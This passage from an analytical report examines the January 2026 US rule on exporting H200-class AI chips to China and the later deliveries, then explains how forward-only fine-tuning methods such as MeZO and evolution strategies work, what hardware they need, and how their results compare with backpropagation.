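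The chips still need a licence. What changed is how BIS judges the application. It now reviews exports from the United States to users in China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip is below two limits:

- a TPP of 21,000;
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s.

The second limit covers all traffic between the chip and its DRAM, the memory that holds a model's weights while the chip works on them. High-bandwidth memory is one form of DRAM. The limit applies to traffic inside or outside the package, except traffic that already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial. The table compares the limits with commonly reported specifications, and its last column divides peak 16-bit arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth.

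| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Peak operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | 218 |
| January 2026 limits | 21,000 | 6.5 TB/s | 202 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |

The limits are just above the MI325X and well below the B200. BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips the rule covers. It appears to have based the limits on existing products, to admit one generation and exclude the next.

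The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. The cap is expressed in units in the preamble and in aggregate TPP in the binding text, but the two are equivalent for a single model of chip. CNAS estimated that the cap would allow up to 850,000 H200s, and it expected this limit to grow little because American buyers had moved on to newer chips.

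Nvidia made the H20 only for China, so this cap, which is based on US shipments, would give the H20 an allowance of zero. According to its summary, the rule also limits case-by-case review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. A manufacturer can therefore no longer qualify for the easier review by cutting down a chip for the Chinese market unless it also sold that chip in the United States.

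An independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample of its choosing, and it must confirm that the TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and amount of memory in the package do not exceed the figures in the application. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth or the amount of memory. According to CNAS, the testing requirement also gives the government a way to collect its fee. The US Constitution restricts taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on that import.

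Exporters must also certify that the sale will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers, and that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. CNAS considered these conditions almost entirely unenforceable because the factories that make H200s also make Blackwell chips and could not meet demand, and because a buyer inside China can pass chips on. The objection about buyers passing chips on has since gained some support. A Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Nvidia had also passed on comments from Alibaba and ByteDance about the conditions while the government was preparing them, according to the same report. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted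 any of their changes.

### What remains of the distinction

Allowing exports of the H200 leaves very little of the separation between training and inference chips. Companies around the world have trained large models on the H200 and on the H100, which has the same arithmetic performance and also falls below the new limits. CNAS judged that the permitted quantity would be enough to train models at least as good as the leading American ones of the time.

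A chip at the limits for both TPP and memory bandwidth would perform about 202 operations per byte of memory traffic, almost the same as the H200 and more than five times the H20's 37. BIS therefore left room for chips that are strong in both arithmetic and memory. A specialised inference chip could exceed the 6,500 GB/s bandwidth limit at a tenth of the permitted TPP and, if it needed a licence, would face a presumption of denial.

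3A090 still uses a chip's arithmetic performance to decide whether it needs a licence, so the original proxy for training remains in the regulations. For chips that need a licence, the outcome now depends mainly on the chip's generation, the quantity and the buyer. The chip's intended use matters only under the bans on military and weapons purposes and some conditions on cloud services and trained weights. Trump has also discussed future sales in terms of generations. In November 2026 he suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's account of a Fox News interview.

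The H200 makes unusual methods less necessary for modifying existing models. Two H200s have 282 GB of memory, enough for the 208 GB of training state in the 13-billion-parameter example and some activations, so a buyer who can get them can fine-tune such a model by ordinary backpropagation. Forward-only fine-tuning matters more to buyers who have only weaker chips, or too few of them. That was still the situation in much of China in 2026, because few H200s arrived.

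### Approvals, deliveries and Nvidia's halt

In February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Kessler said a "very small quantity" had been delivered (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

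The US government had approved far more by then. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that the government had cleared 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The number cleared is close to the maximum CNAS had expected the 50% cap to allow for these two chips.

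China's government held up deliveries of the H200. In January, its customs authorities reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country. By August, the government was issuing import licences case by case, and the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US-approved allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

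Beijing's policy reversed the logic once used to justify selling the H20. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could seek permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. The different treatment of training and inference suggests Beijing considered domestic chips adequate for inference sooner than for training. It also weakens the argument that selling inference chips keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American technology, because inference is the market Beijing most wanted to reserve for its own manufacturers.

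On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. It has not disclosed how much of that came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* pointed out.

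Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had left the company the week before, amid growing scrutiny of chip smuggling. On 1 December he conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. The day before Kress spoke, the US government had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries.

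Chinese companies are still ordering Nvidia chips that fall below the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would let it block licences to sell advanced chips to countries such as China. The draft introduced in December 2025 covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

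## How forward-only fine-tuning works and what hardware it needs

A developer can fine-tune a model without a backward pass by changing the weights slightly at random, measuring whether the model does better or worse, and adjusting the weights accordingly. This measurement requires only forward passes, which chips sold for inference already perform. Zeroth-order methods usually measure the loss on examples with known answers, while evolution strategies usually measure a reward for answers the model generates.

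### MeZO step by step

Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer, in 2023, and many later methods build on it. One training step runs as follows:

1. The program picks a batch of training examples and a random seed. The seed fixes the output of a random number generator, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.
2. From the seed, the program generates one random number per weight, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Together these numbers form a direction, z. The program adds ε·z to the weights, where ε is a small number such as 0.001.
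3. It runs the batch through the model and records the loss.
4. It generates z again from the seed, subtracts 2ε·z, which puts the weights on the other side of their starting point, and records the loss there.
5. It adds ε·z to return to the starting point and turns the two losses into a single number, g.
6. It generates z one last time and changes each weight in proportion to g and to that weight's entry in z.

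With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] ÷ 2ε

θ ← θ − η · g · z

The number g measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction z, and g·z is the gradient estimate. If the loss rises along z, g is positive and the update moves the weights in the opposite direction.

For example, a model might have only two weights, a = 3 and b = 1, and a loss of a² + 2b², which starts at 11. The true gradient is (6, 4), so both weights should fall. If the seed gives z = (0.5, −1) and ε is 0.1, the loss is 10.9225 at (3.05, 0.9) and 11.1225 at (2.95, 1.1), so g = −0.2 ÷ 0.2 = −1 and the estimated gradient is (−0.5, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (3.05, 0.9). The loss falls slightly, although a moves the wrong way. A true gradient step with the same learning rate would have reached (2.4, 0.6) and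 a loss of 6.48.

Another seed might give z = (1, 0.5), for which g is 8 and the estimate is (8, 4), much closer to the true gradient. The errors cancel over many random directions, so the average estimate equals the gradient, apart from a small error that shrinks with ε.

In a large model, a single estimate of the gradient is almost all error. Malladi and colleagues show that its squared length is, on average, the squared length of the gradient multiplied by the number of weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimate is about 114,000 times as long as the gradient, so the learning rate has to be tiny. They used about one millionth or less for the OPT models. According to classical theory, training should slow down in proportion to the number of weights, which would make the method useless for language models.

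They argue that MeZO works anyway because the loss of a pretrained model curves noticeably in only a few directions. Random movement in the other directions does little harm, so the slowdown depends on how many directions have noticeable curvature. They assumed this from earlier work on neural networks, because measuring it on a large language model would have taken too much computation. They also found that MeZO worked only with a prompt that made the task resemble the text prediction the model had already learned. Both the theory and this finding rely on a model that is already well trained. Neither is a reason to expect MeZO to replace backpropagation in pretraining, so MeZO does not undermine the premise's claim about frontier pretraining.

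### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test a population of random changes before each update. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A simple program can check the result.

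In each iteration, their software creates 30 altered versions of the model by adding a different random direction zₙ to the weights each time. Every version answers the same kind of prompts and earns a reward. The software then rescales the 30 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives each version a score sₙ, and updates the original weights:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ sₙzₙ

Here N is the population size and α is the learning rate. If three versions received rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their scores would be about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update would move the weights away from the first version's direction and towards the third's, and the second's would have no effect. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights, so it was surprising that a population of 30 was enough for models with billions.

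By default, MeZO tests one direction from both sides and immediately updates the weights, while this version of evolution strategies tests 30 directions from one side each and combines the results. The two methods usually also differ in what they measure, although Malladi and colleagues also ran MeZO to maximise accuracy and F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Backpropagation cannot optimise either score directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves both scores unchanged.

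Whether fine-tuning measures a model by loss or by reward affects the hardware it needs. To compute the loss on a known answer, the model processes all the tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Computing a reward requires the model to generate an answer first, one token at a time. Qiu and colleagues used the most likely token at each step for every version of the model, so that differences in reward came from the weights, not random sampling.

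### Memory

A simple implementation of the zeroth-order update stores z, which is as large as the model, so it needs twice the memory of inference. MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates z from it when needed. In practice, it alters one weight matrix at a time, which takes temporary memory the size of the largest matrix, 0.86 GB for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. It keeps no gradients and can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them.

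The table shows the GPU memory that Malladi and colleagues measured, with the number of 80 GB A100s in brackets. Prefix tuning trains a few added vectors by backpropagation and leaves the model's own weights frozen. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA used a similar amount of memory to prefix tuning.

| OPT model | Inference or MeZO | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
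| 2.7 billion | 7 GB (1) | 29 GB (1) | 55 GB (1) |
| 13 billion | 26 GB (1) | 158 GB (2) | 316 GB (4) |
| 30 billion | 58 GB (1) | 315 GB (4) | 633 GB (8) |
| 66 billion | 128 GB (2) | (8) | (16) |

This is the source of the paper's best-known comparison, that one A100 could tune a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with full backpropagation. The 2023 comparison probably overstates MeZO's advantage somewhat. The backpropagation runs did not use checkpointing to reduce activation memory. Some of the multi-GPU runs may also have needed less memory than the table shows, because the measuring tool counts memory that the training software has reserved but is not using, and every multi-GPU figure for backpropagation is between 98% and 99% of the installed memory. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which did not fill its card, full fine-tuning took about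 8 times as much memory as inference, not 12.

Backpropagation also needs less memory than it used to. *LiftQuant* (2026) describes tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with Adam on a single 80 GB A100. The weights stayed frozen in a low-bit format, and Adam trained only the scaling factors and a set of transformation matrices, on about 17 million tokens of text. The run was meant to restore quality lost in compression, a narrower job than teaching a model a new task. But it included a backward pass through a model more than twice the size of the largest that MeZO could tune on the same card in 2023. Forward-only methods still use less memory, but a buyer with one large card no longer depends on them.

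MeZO would save less memory if it needed an optimizer like Adam, which stores two extra numbers per weight. Malladi and colleagues found that an Adam version of MeZO did better only sometimes, and they showed how to recompute those numbers from saved losses and seeds. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports that Adam-style methods have no convergence advantage over a well-tuned plain version. Adam helps ordinary training by adjusting the step size for each weight. A zeroth-order gradient estimate is one number multiplied by random entries of the same typical size, so it contains little information about which weights need larger steps.

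If even the weights do not fit on the chip, the operator can keep them in the server's ordinary memory and stream them to the chip block by block. *DistZO2* (2025) reports that an earlier system, ZO2, fine-tuned models of up to 175 billion parameters in 18 GB of GPU memory without losing speed. Streaming avoids a slowdown only if the computation takes at least as long as the transfer. At 16 bits, the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 GB and need 5.5 seconds to cross a typical 64 GB/s server connection. An H100 running at its peak rate would have to process nearly 8,000 tokens per step to compute for that long, while a chip with slower arithmetic would need fewer.

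All of these savings require more steps, often tens of times as many for MeZO, according to *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

### Communication between chips

Copies of a model trained in parallel by backpropagation have to average their gradients at every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each copy's 16-bit gradients take up 16 GB. Averaging them across eight chips with the ring method requires each chip to send about 28 GB per step.

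Workers running forward-only methods need to exchange very little data, because they can regenerate each random direction from its seed. Suppose 30 workers start with identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each draws its own seed, tests the corresponding direction and sends the others its seed and reward. The seed takes 8 bytes and the reward 4, so the 30 messages total 360 bytes. Every worker can then generate all 30 directions and compute the same update, which keeps the copies identical without sending weights or gradients. In MeZO the workers can instead share one seed, score different examples and average their losses.

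The 1 GB/s outside connection that BIS floated in 2023 as a safeguard against large training clusters would take 16 seconds to carry one set of those gradients, but less than a microsecond, plus network delay, to carry the 360 bytes. LoRA also works over a slow connection, as the earlier calculation for GPT-3 showed, but only because it trains a small set of added weights. Evolution strategies and MeZO can change every weight in the model over the same connection, or even over an ordinary internet line.

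Existing software does not always take full advantage of this. In the algorithm that Qiu and colleagues published, the parallel processes receive seeds, but only the main process computes the update, and the others then adopt the new weights. If they copy the weights, 16 GB has to travel to each process. If each process repeats the update instead, it needs no bandwidth between chips, but it takes time to generate the 240 billion random numbers this model requires per iteration.

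The saving also applies only between complete copies of the model. If a model is too large for one chip, the operator has to split it over several, and those chips must exchange activations in every forward pass, as they do in inference. Forward-only fine-tuning therefore needs hardly any more interconnect than inference on the same model.

The same trick shrinks the record of a finished run. Malladi and colleagues point out that one starting seed and the value of g at each step are enough to rebuild a fine-tuned model from the original weights, without training data or forward passes. Anyone rebuilding it would need the same random number generator. For the 66-billion-parameter model and 20,000 steps, the record takes less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a set of LoRA matrices.

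### Low-precision and integer weights

Operators often quantize weights for inference, storing them in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, a 13-billion-parameter model takes 6.5 GB instead of 26. Coarse formats cause trouble in training because rounding can erase small updates. Near 0.02, values in the common 16-bit format FP16 are about 0.000015 apart, and any change smaller than half that gap is lost. With a learning rate of one millionth and an entry of 1 in z, g must exceed about 7.6 to change the weight.

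Ordinary training avoids the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. According to *ECO* (2026), most methods that train models for low-precision use still rely on such a copy. ECO avoids the copy by storing the rounding errors in the optimizer's momentum record and feeding them back into later steps. Plain MeZO keeps no momentum record, so it can't use this method.

With 4-bit integers, rounding can erase even the trial step. A typical scheme divides the weights into groups, gives each group a scale, and stores each weight as an integer from −7 to 7 that is multiplied by the scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as 2. Adding a perturbation of 0.001 makes the weight 0.021, or 2.1 times the scale, which rounds back to 2. If that happened throughout the model, the two trial versions would be identical, g would be zero and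 the model would learn nothing.

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization*, perturb the scales, which are continuous numbers, and keep the integers fixed. Their method, QZO, otherwise works like MeZO. It runs two forward passes, computes one value of g, and updates the scales along the same random direction. Raising the scale in the example from 0.0100 to 0.0101 changes the weight of 0.02 to 0.0202 and changes every other weight in the group by the same 1%.

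Adjusting only the scales limits what fine-tuning can change. The 4-bit models had one scale for each group of 128 weights, so a model with 7 billion parameters has about 55 million scales. Weights in a group grow or shrink together, and a weight stored as 0 stays at 0. The paper nevertheless reports results on a par with MeZO on unquantized models, in tests on five standard language datasets. It also reports that fine-tuning a 4-bit model took less than an eighteenth of the memory of full 16-bit fine-tuning, and that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 2-bit weights fitted on one 24 GB GPU.

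Training often collapsed in their first attempts because an occasional huge value of g threw the model off course. They solved this by capping the magnitude of g at a fixed maximum. They state that the capped estimate still equals the true gradient on average, which cannot be quite right, because the cap shortens the average estimate if it ever takes effect. But for small perturbations the average still points in the right direction, so the error acts like a lower learning rate.

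*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the forward passes themselves in 4-bit or 8-bit precision. According to Shang and colleagues, methods of this kind also round the random direction and update the discrete weights directly, which means rounding the weights again at every step. QZO mainly saves memory, whereas low-precision forward passes can also use the fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that many chips offer for inference. Zhou and colleagues argue that backpropagation is prone to errors at such precision. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, QuZO used about a third as much memory as comparable quantized methods that use backpropagation.

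Backpropagation can also tune models with 4-bit weights. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses gradient information to propose new integer values and keeps the proposals that lower the loss of the actual 4-bit model. The advantage of forward-only methods is that they can tune a quantized model on hardware that can only run inference.

### Fine-tuning on a serving engine

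Until recently, most programs for zeroth-order fine-tuning ran inside ordinary training software, which wastes time. A MeZO step rewrites all the weights four times, three to perturb and restore them and one to update them. For a 13-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, each rewrite reads 26 GB and writes 26 GB. The four rewrites take an H100 at least 62 milliseconds, not counting the time spent generating random numbers, and the model scores no text during them.

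*LLM Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning is an Inference Workload* (May 2026) moves the scoring from the training loop into vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. Besides batching requests, such engines can run many fine-tuned variants of one model at once. They keep a single copy of the original weights and attach a different pair of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, to each request.

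The paper uses adapters to represent the changes that zeroth-order training makes. This suits LoZO, a variant of MeZO whose random direction for each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, the same form as a LoRA adapter. The software can express a step along z and a step in the opposite direction as two adapters, and the engine computes the batch's loss with each. Outside the engine, the software only has to draw the direction, compute g and update the adapter. The large weight matrices stay fixed during scoring, so they could remain quantized while the adapters hold the changes at higher precision.

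The main test trained the 13-billion-parameter OPT model for 20,000 steps on SST-2, a task that involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The estimated training time fell from 4.15 hours with LoZO's official software (about 747 milliseconds per step) to 0.51 hours with vLLM (about 92 milliseconds per step), a speed-up of 8.13 times. The tuned model classified 93.1% of the full validation set correctly. Further tests on OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters measured only the core of the training step, where the speed-ups were 2.34 to 7.72 times.

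Another experiment used adapters of much higher rank to imitate MeZO's unrestricted random directions. The loss curve was similar to MeZO's, but the speed-up was at most 2.55 times. Larger adapters need more arithmetic and memory traffic, which probably explains the smaller speed-up.

These speed-ups are relative to older zeroth-order software, not to backpropagation. They come from removing waste in that software and don't reduce the number of steps. The full-length run also used a 2022 model on an easy task with short texts, so it doesn't show how well the approach handles harder tasks. Regardless of the size of the speed-up, an installation that can serve a model with adapters already has nearly all the hardware and software it needs to fine-tune that model, which is the result relevant to export controls.

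*Enabling Resource-Efficient On-Device Fine-Tuning of LLMs Using Only Inference Engines* (2024) had already proposed zeroth-order fine-tuning for much less powerful devices, whose software often doesn't support backward passes. Its method tests several random directions in parallel, with fewer examples for each. The paper reports that this gives better results than testing a single direction on a larger batch, without using more computation or time.

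An inference workload can still be limited by the arithmetic speed of a chip sold for inference. With 16-bit weights, each token in a batch adds roughly one operation per byte of weights read, so on an H100 arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 tokens. MeZO's OPT runs scored 16 examples at a time, which at 400 tokens each is 6,400 tokens, more than 20 times that threshold. MeZO therefore depends mostly on arithmetic speed, which is what the export rules restrict. Evolution strategies with generated answers spend most of their time producing tokens one by one, so they depend much more on memory bandwidth. If each version in the population has its own full set of altered weights, the chip can batch only that version's prompts together, which makes large batches harder to form. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory is therefore better suited to evolution strategies than to MeZO.

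## What forward-only fine-tuning has achieved, and its cost in arithmetic

Forward-only fine-tuning on inference hardware matters for export controls only if the tuned models are good enough to use and the extra forward passes are practical to run. When a developer has correct answers to train on, MeZO and its successors come fairly close to backpropagation in performance but use far more arithmetic. When the developer can only score the answers a model generates, evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning and don't need many more answers.

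### MeZO and FZOO against Adam

Malladi and colleagues ran their main comparison in 2023 on OPT-13B, with 1,000 training examples for each of 11 language tasks. On 7 of the 11, MeZO beat full fine-tuning with Adam or came within one percentage point of it. That count uses the best result from three versions of MeZO, two of which trained only small added parts of the model. The version that changed all the weights met the same standard on 6 tasks.

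Across the 11 tasks, the untuned model averages 53.3, full-weight MeZO 69.4 and Adam 72.5. These averages slightly understate Adam's usual lead, because they include two tasks, COPA and ReCoRD, on which Adam made the model worse than it was before training and scored below MeZO. On the other nine, MeZO averages 65.9 and Adam 71.6. The widest gap is on CB, which asks whether a passage supports a statement. Adam reached 83.9% there and the best version of MeZO 69.6%. On SQuAD, where the model writes a short answer to a question about a passage, the two were almost level, at 84.9 for Adam and 84.7 for MeZO.

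MeZO's results depend heavily on the prompt. With RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model, MeZO reached 89.6% accuracy on film-review sentiment when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. Without the prompt it reached 51.9%, about the same as guessing between two labels. On a test with six topic labels, removing the prompt lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 19.5%.

Malladi and colleagues also tuned OPT-66B, but compared it only with the untuned model, with and without examples in the prompt. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.5% to 93.6%. On RTE, another test of whether one text follows from a second, it fell from 67.2% to 66.4%. Full-weight MeZO failed to learn SQuAD at this size without further adjustment of its settings.

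Dang and colleagues developed FZOO, a successor to MeZO that tests several random directions per step, usually eight, and takes larger steps where the resulting losses differ little. They report average accuracy about 3% higher than MeZO's in relative terms, or about two percentage points: from 70.7 to 73.0 on Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), from 75.4 to 77.2 on Llama 3 (8 billion) and from 68.8 to 70.7 on OPT-13B. FZOO's average on OPT-13B is 1.8 points below Adam's in Malladi and colleagues' runs on the same 11 tasks. In a direct comparison on RoBERTa-large, with 16 training examples per label, FZOO averaged 71.4, MeZO 67.4 and Adam 74.9.

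Forward-only fine-tuning has therefore closed much, but not all, of the gap on tasks of this kind. The tasks are also easy by current standards. Most require a label or a short phrase as the answer, and the OPT models date from 2022.

### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2025. They applied evolution strategies (ES) to seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, both of which use backpropagation. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt and is updated to make those that scored above the group's average more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older method that usually trains a second network to predict the reward.

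On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, ES beat PPO and GRPO on every model, raising accuracy by 36.4 points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. All methods evaluated the same total number of training samples. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run but tuned them for each reinforcement-learning run, which should have favoured the baselines. On the smallest model, ES reached 14.4% accuracy, while PPO and GRPO both stayed below 1%.

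Two groups have since repeated the comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' ES program with a different implementation of GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy on Countdown in per cent. For Qiu and colleagues it shows the better of two GRPO runs, and for Hoy and colleagues it shows the longer of two ES runs.

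| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6 | 74.5 |

On the Llama model, the two ES results are close, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the second study. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES also did better in the second study, but GRPO's score almost quadrupled. Much of the lead over GRPO that Qiu and colleagues found for ES on these small models therefore seems to come from GRPO runs that went badly. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in implementation, settings or evaluation method as possible causes.

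Abdi and colleagues also tested both models on three sets of mathematics problems. Including Countdown, GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight pairings of model and task. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, which is about right for every pairing except Llama on Countdown, where the gap is 22 points.

Hoy and colleagues found the opposite order on Qwen3-4B. After 300 iterations, ES led GRPO on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 iterations, it led on three but trailed on chemistry questions, 68.1% to 74.9%. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports that EGGROLL, a faster version of ES, is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Neither method is clearly better, but ES only has to match GRPO to matter for the export rules. Without a backward pass, it has kept up with standard reinforcement learning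 on models of up to 8 billion parameters, though it fell far short on one very small model.

### Forgetting

A model can lose older abilities as it learns a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With ES, the model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations. Further training added little on Countdown but kept lowering the HellaSwag score, which ended roughly 10% below its peak. The HellaSwag score stayed stable when they trained the model with GRPO instead.

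Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES iterations for each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while a GRPO-trained model's score rose to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. With 300 iterations per task, the ES model also lost much of what it had learned on the earlier tasks.

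The likely cause is that ES moves the weights much further than it needs to. Hoy and colleagues treat most of the movement as a random walk and predict its length:

(distance moved)² ≈ α² · d · T ÷ N

Here α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the population size. The experiments used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With 4 billion weights and 100 iterations, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. For all four tasks together, the formula gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by 1.0 and 1.8, respectively. Since a formula that ignores the task predicts the distance so well, nearly all of the movement must be noise. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that ES moves a model 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one.

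Doubling the population would halve the squared distance but double the number of forward passes per iteration. Stopping early takes no extra compute, though it can leave accuracy lower, as it did on the chemistry questions. A developer who wants a model for one job can probably accept a four-point loss in general knowledge from forgetting, but the losses could add up for a developer who wants to keep improving the same model over many rounds.

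Qiu and colleagues had seen little sign of this problem. When they fine-tuned a model to write shorter answers, ES changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues saw something similar on Countdown, the first task in their sequence, where ES changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO did. But ES changed its answers more on tasks it was not training on. Training on mathematics, for example, shifted its chemistry answers far more under ES than under GRPO. These effects varied a lot between runs.

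### The number of parameters

The main theoretical objection to forward-only methods is that their gradient estimates get noisier as the number of weights grows. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that lowers the loss. With 4 billion weights, only about one part in 63,000 of a typical random step points along any given useful direction.

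The reply from Malladi and colleagues, that most of this noise is harmless, starts from a standard bound on the change in loss during one step:

expected change ≤ −η · |∇L|² + ½ · η² · ℓ · E|ĝ|²

The first term is the progress from moving against the true gradient ∇L with learning rate η. The second is the damage from noise in the estimate ĝ. That damage depends on ℓ, the sharpest curvature of the loss in any direction. Classical theory applies this worst-case curvature to all the noise, which is why it predicts such slow training.

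Malladi and colleagues assume that most directions are nearly flat, so they replace the number of weights with the effective rank:

r = sum of the curvatures in all directions ÷ largest curvature

Suppose a model with 13 billion weights has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and 0 in all the others. Then r is 100, and forward-only training is about 100 times slower than ordinary gradient descent, rather than 13 billion times. However, the other curvatures must be very close to 0 for this to hold. If each were one millionth, they would add 13,000 to the sum and raise r to about 13,100.

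Several experiments support the idea that the effective rank is low. Malladi and colleagues found no substantial difference in how fast MeZO learns when it trains all the weights and when it trains only a small set of LoRA matrices. If the number of weights set the speed, training only the LoRA matrices should be much faster. ES also works with a population of 30 on models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, without new settings for each size. The random walk is further evidence, because a model can keep its performance through that much random movement only if most directions barely affect the task.

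The last point also reconciles the reply with *Hyper-ES*. The objection is correct that nearly all of each random step is irrelevant, but an irrelevant step does little harm where the loss is flat. *Hyper-ES* proposes restricting the search to a small space built from directions that already lower the loss, which should waste fewer steps.

The reply is weakest when the task is far from what the model has learned. Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank, and their proof also assumes that the model has already been trained for many steps on the task's objective. The failures without a prompt are consistent with that assumption. Dang and colleagues prove that FZOO converges, but their bound still depends on the number of weights, so it does not explain why the method is fast in practice. Forgetting is another limit, because the loss can be flat in one direction for Countdown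 but steep in the same direction for general knowledge. Moving the weights in that direction can damage an old ability without harming performance on the new task.

Faster implementations do not remove the noise either. EGGROLL saves arithmetic by building its random perturbations from pairs of thin matrices, as LoZO does. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance factor of the gradient estimate for an m by n matrix is mn + 1 with ordinary perturbations, and the thinnest possible matrices add 2(m + n + 1). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that adds 16,386 to 16.8 million, or 0.1%, so the estimate is about as noisy as with ordinary perturbations.

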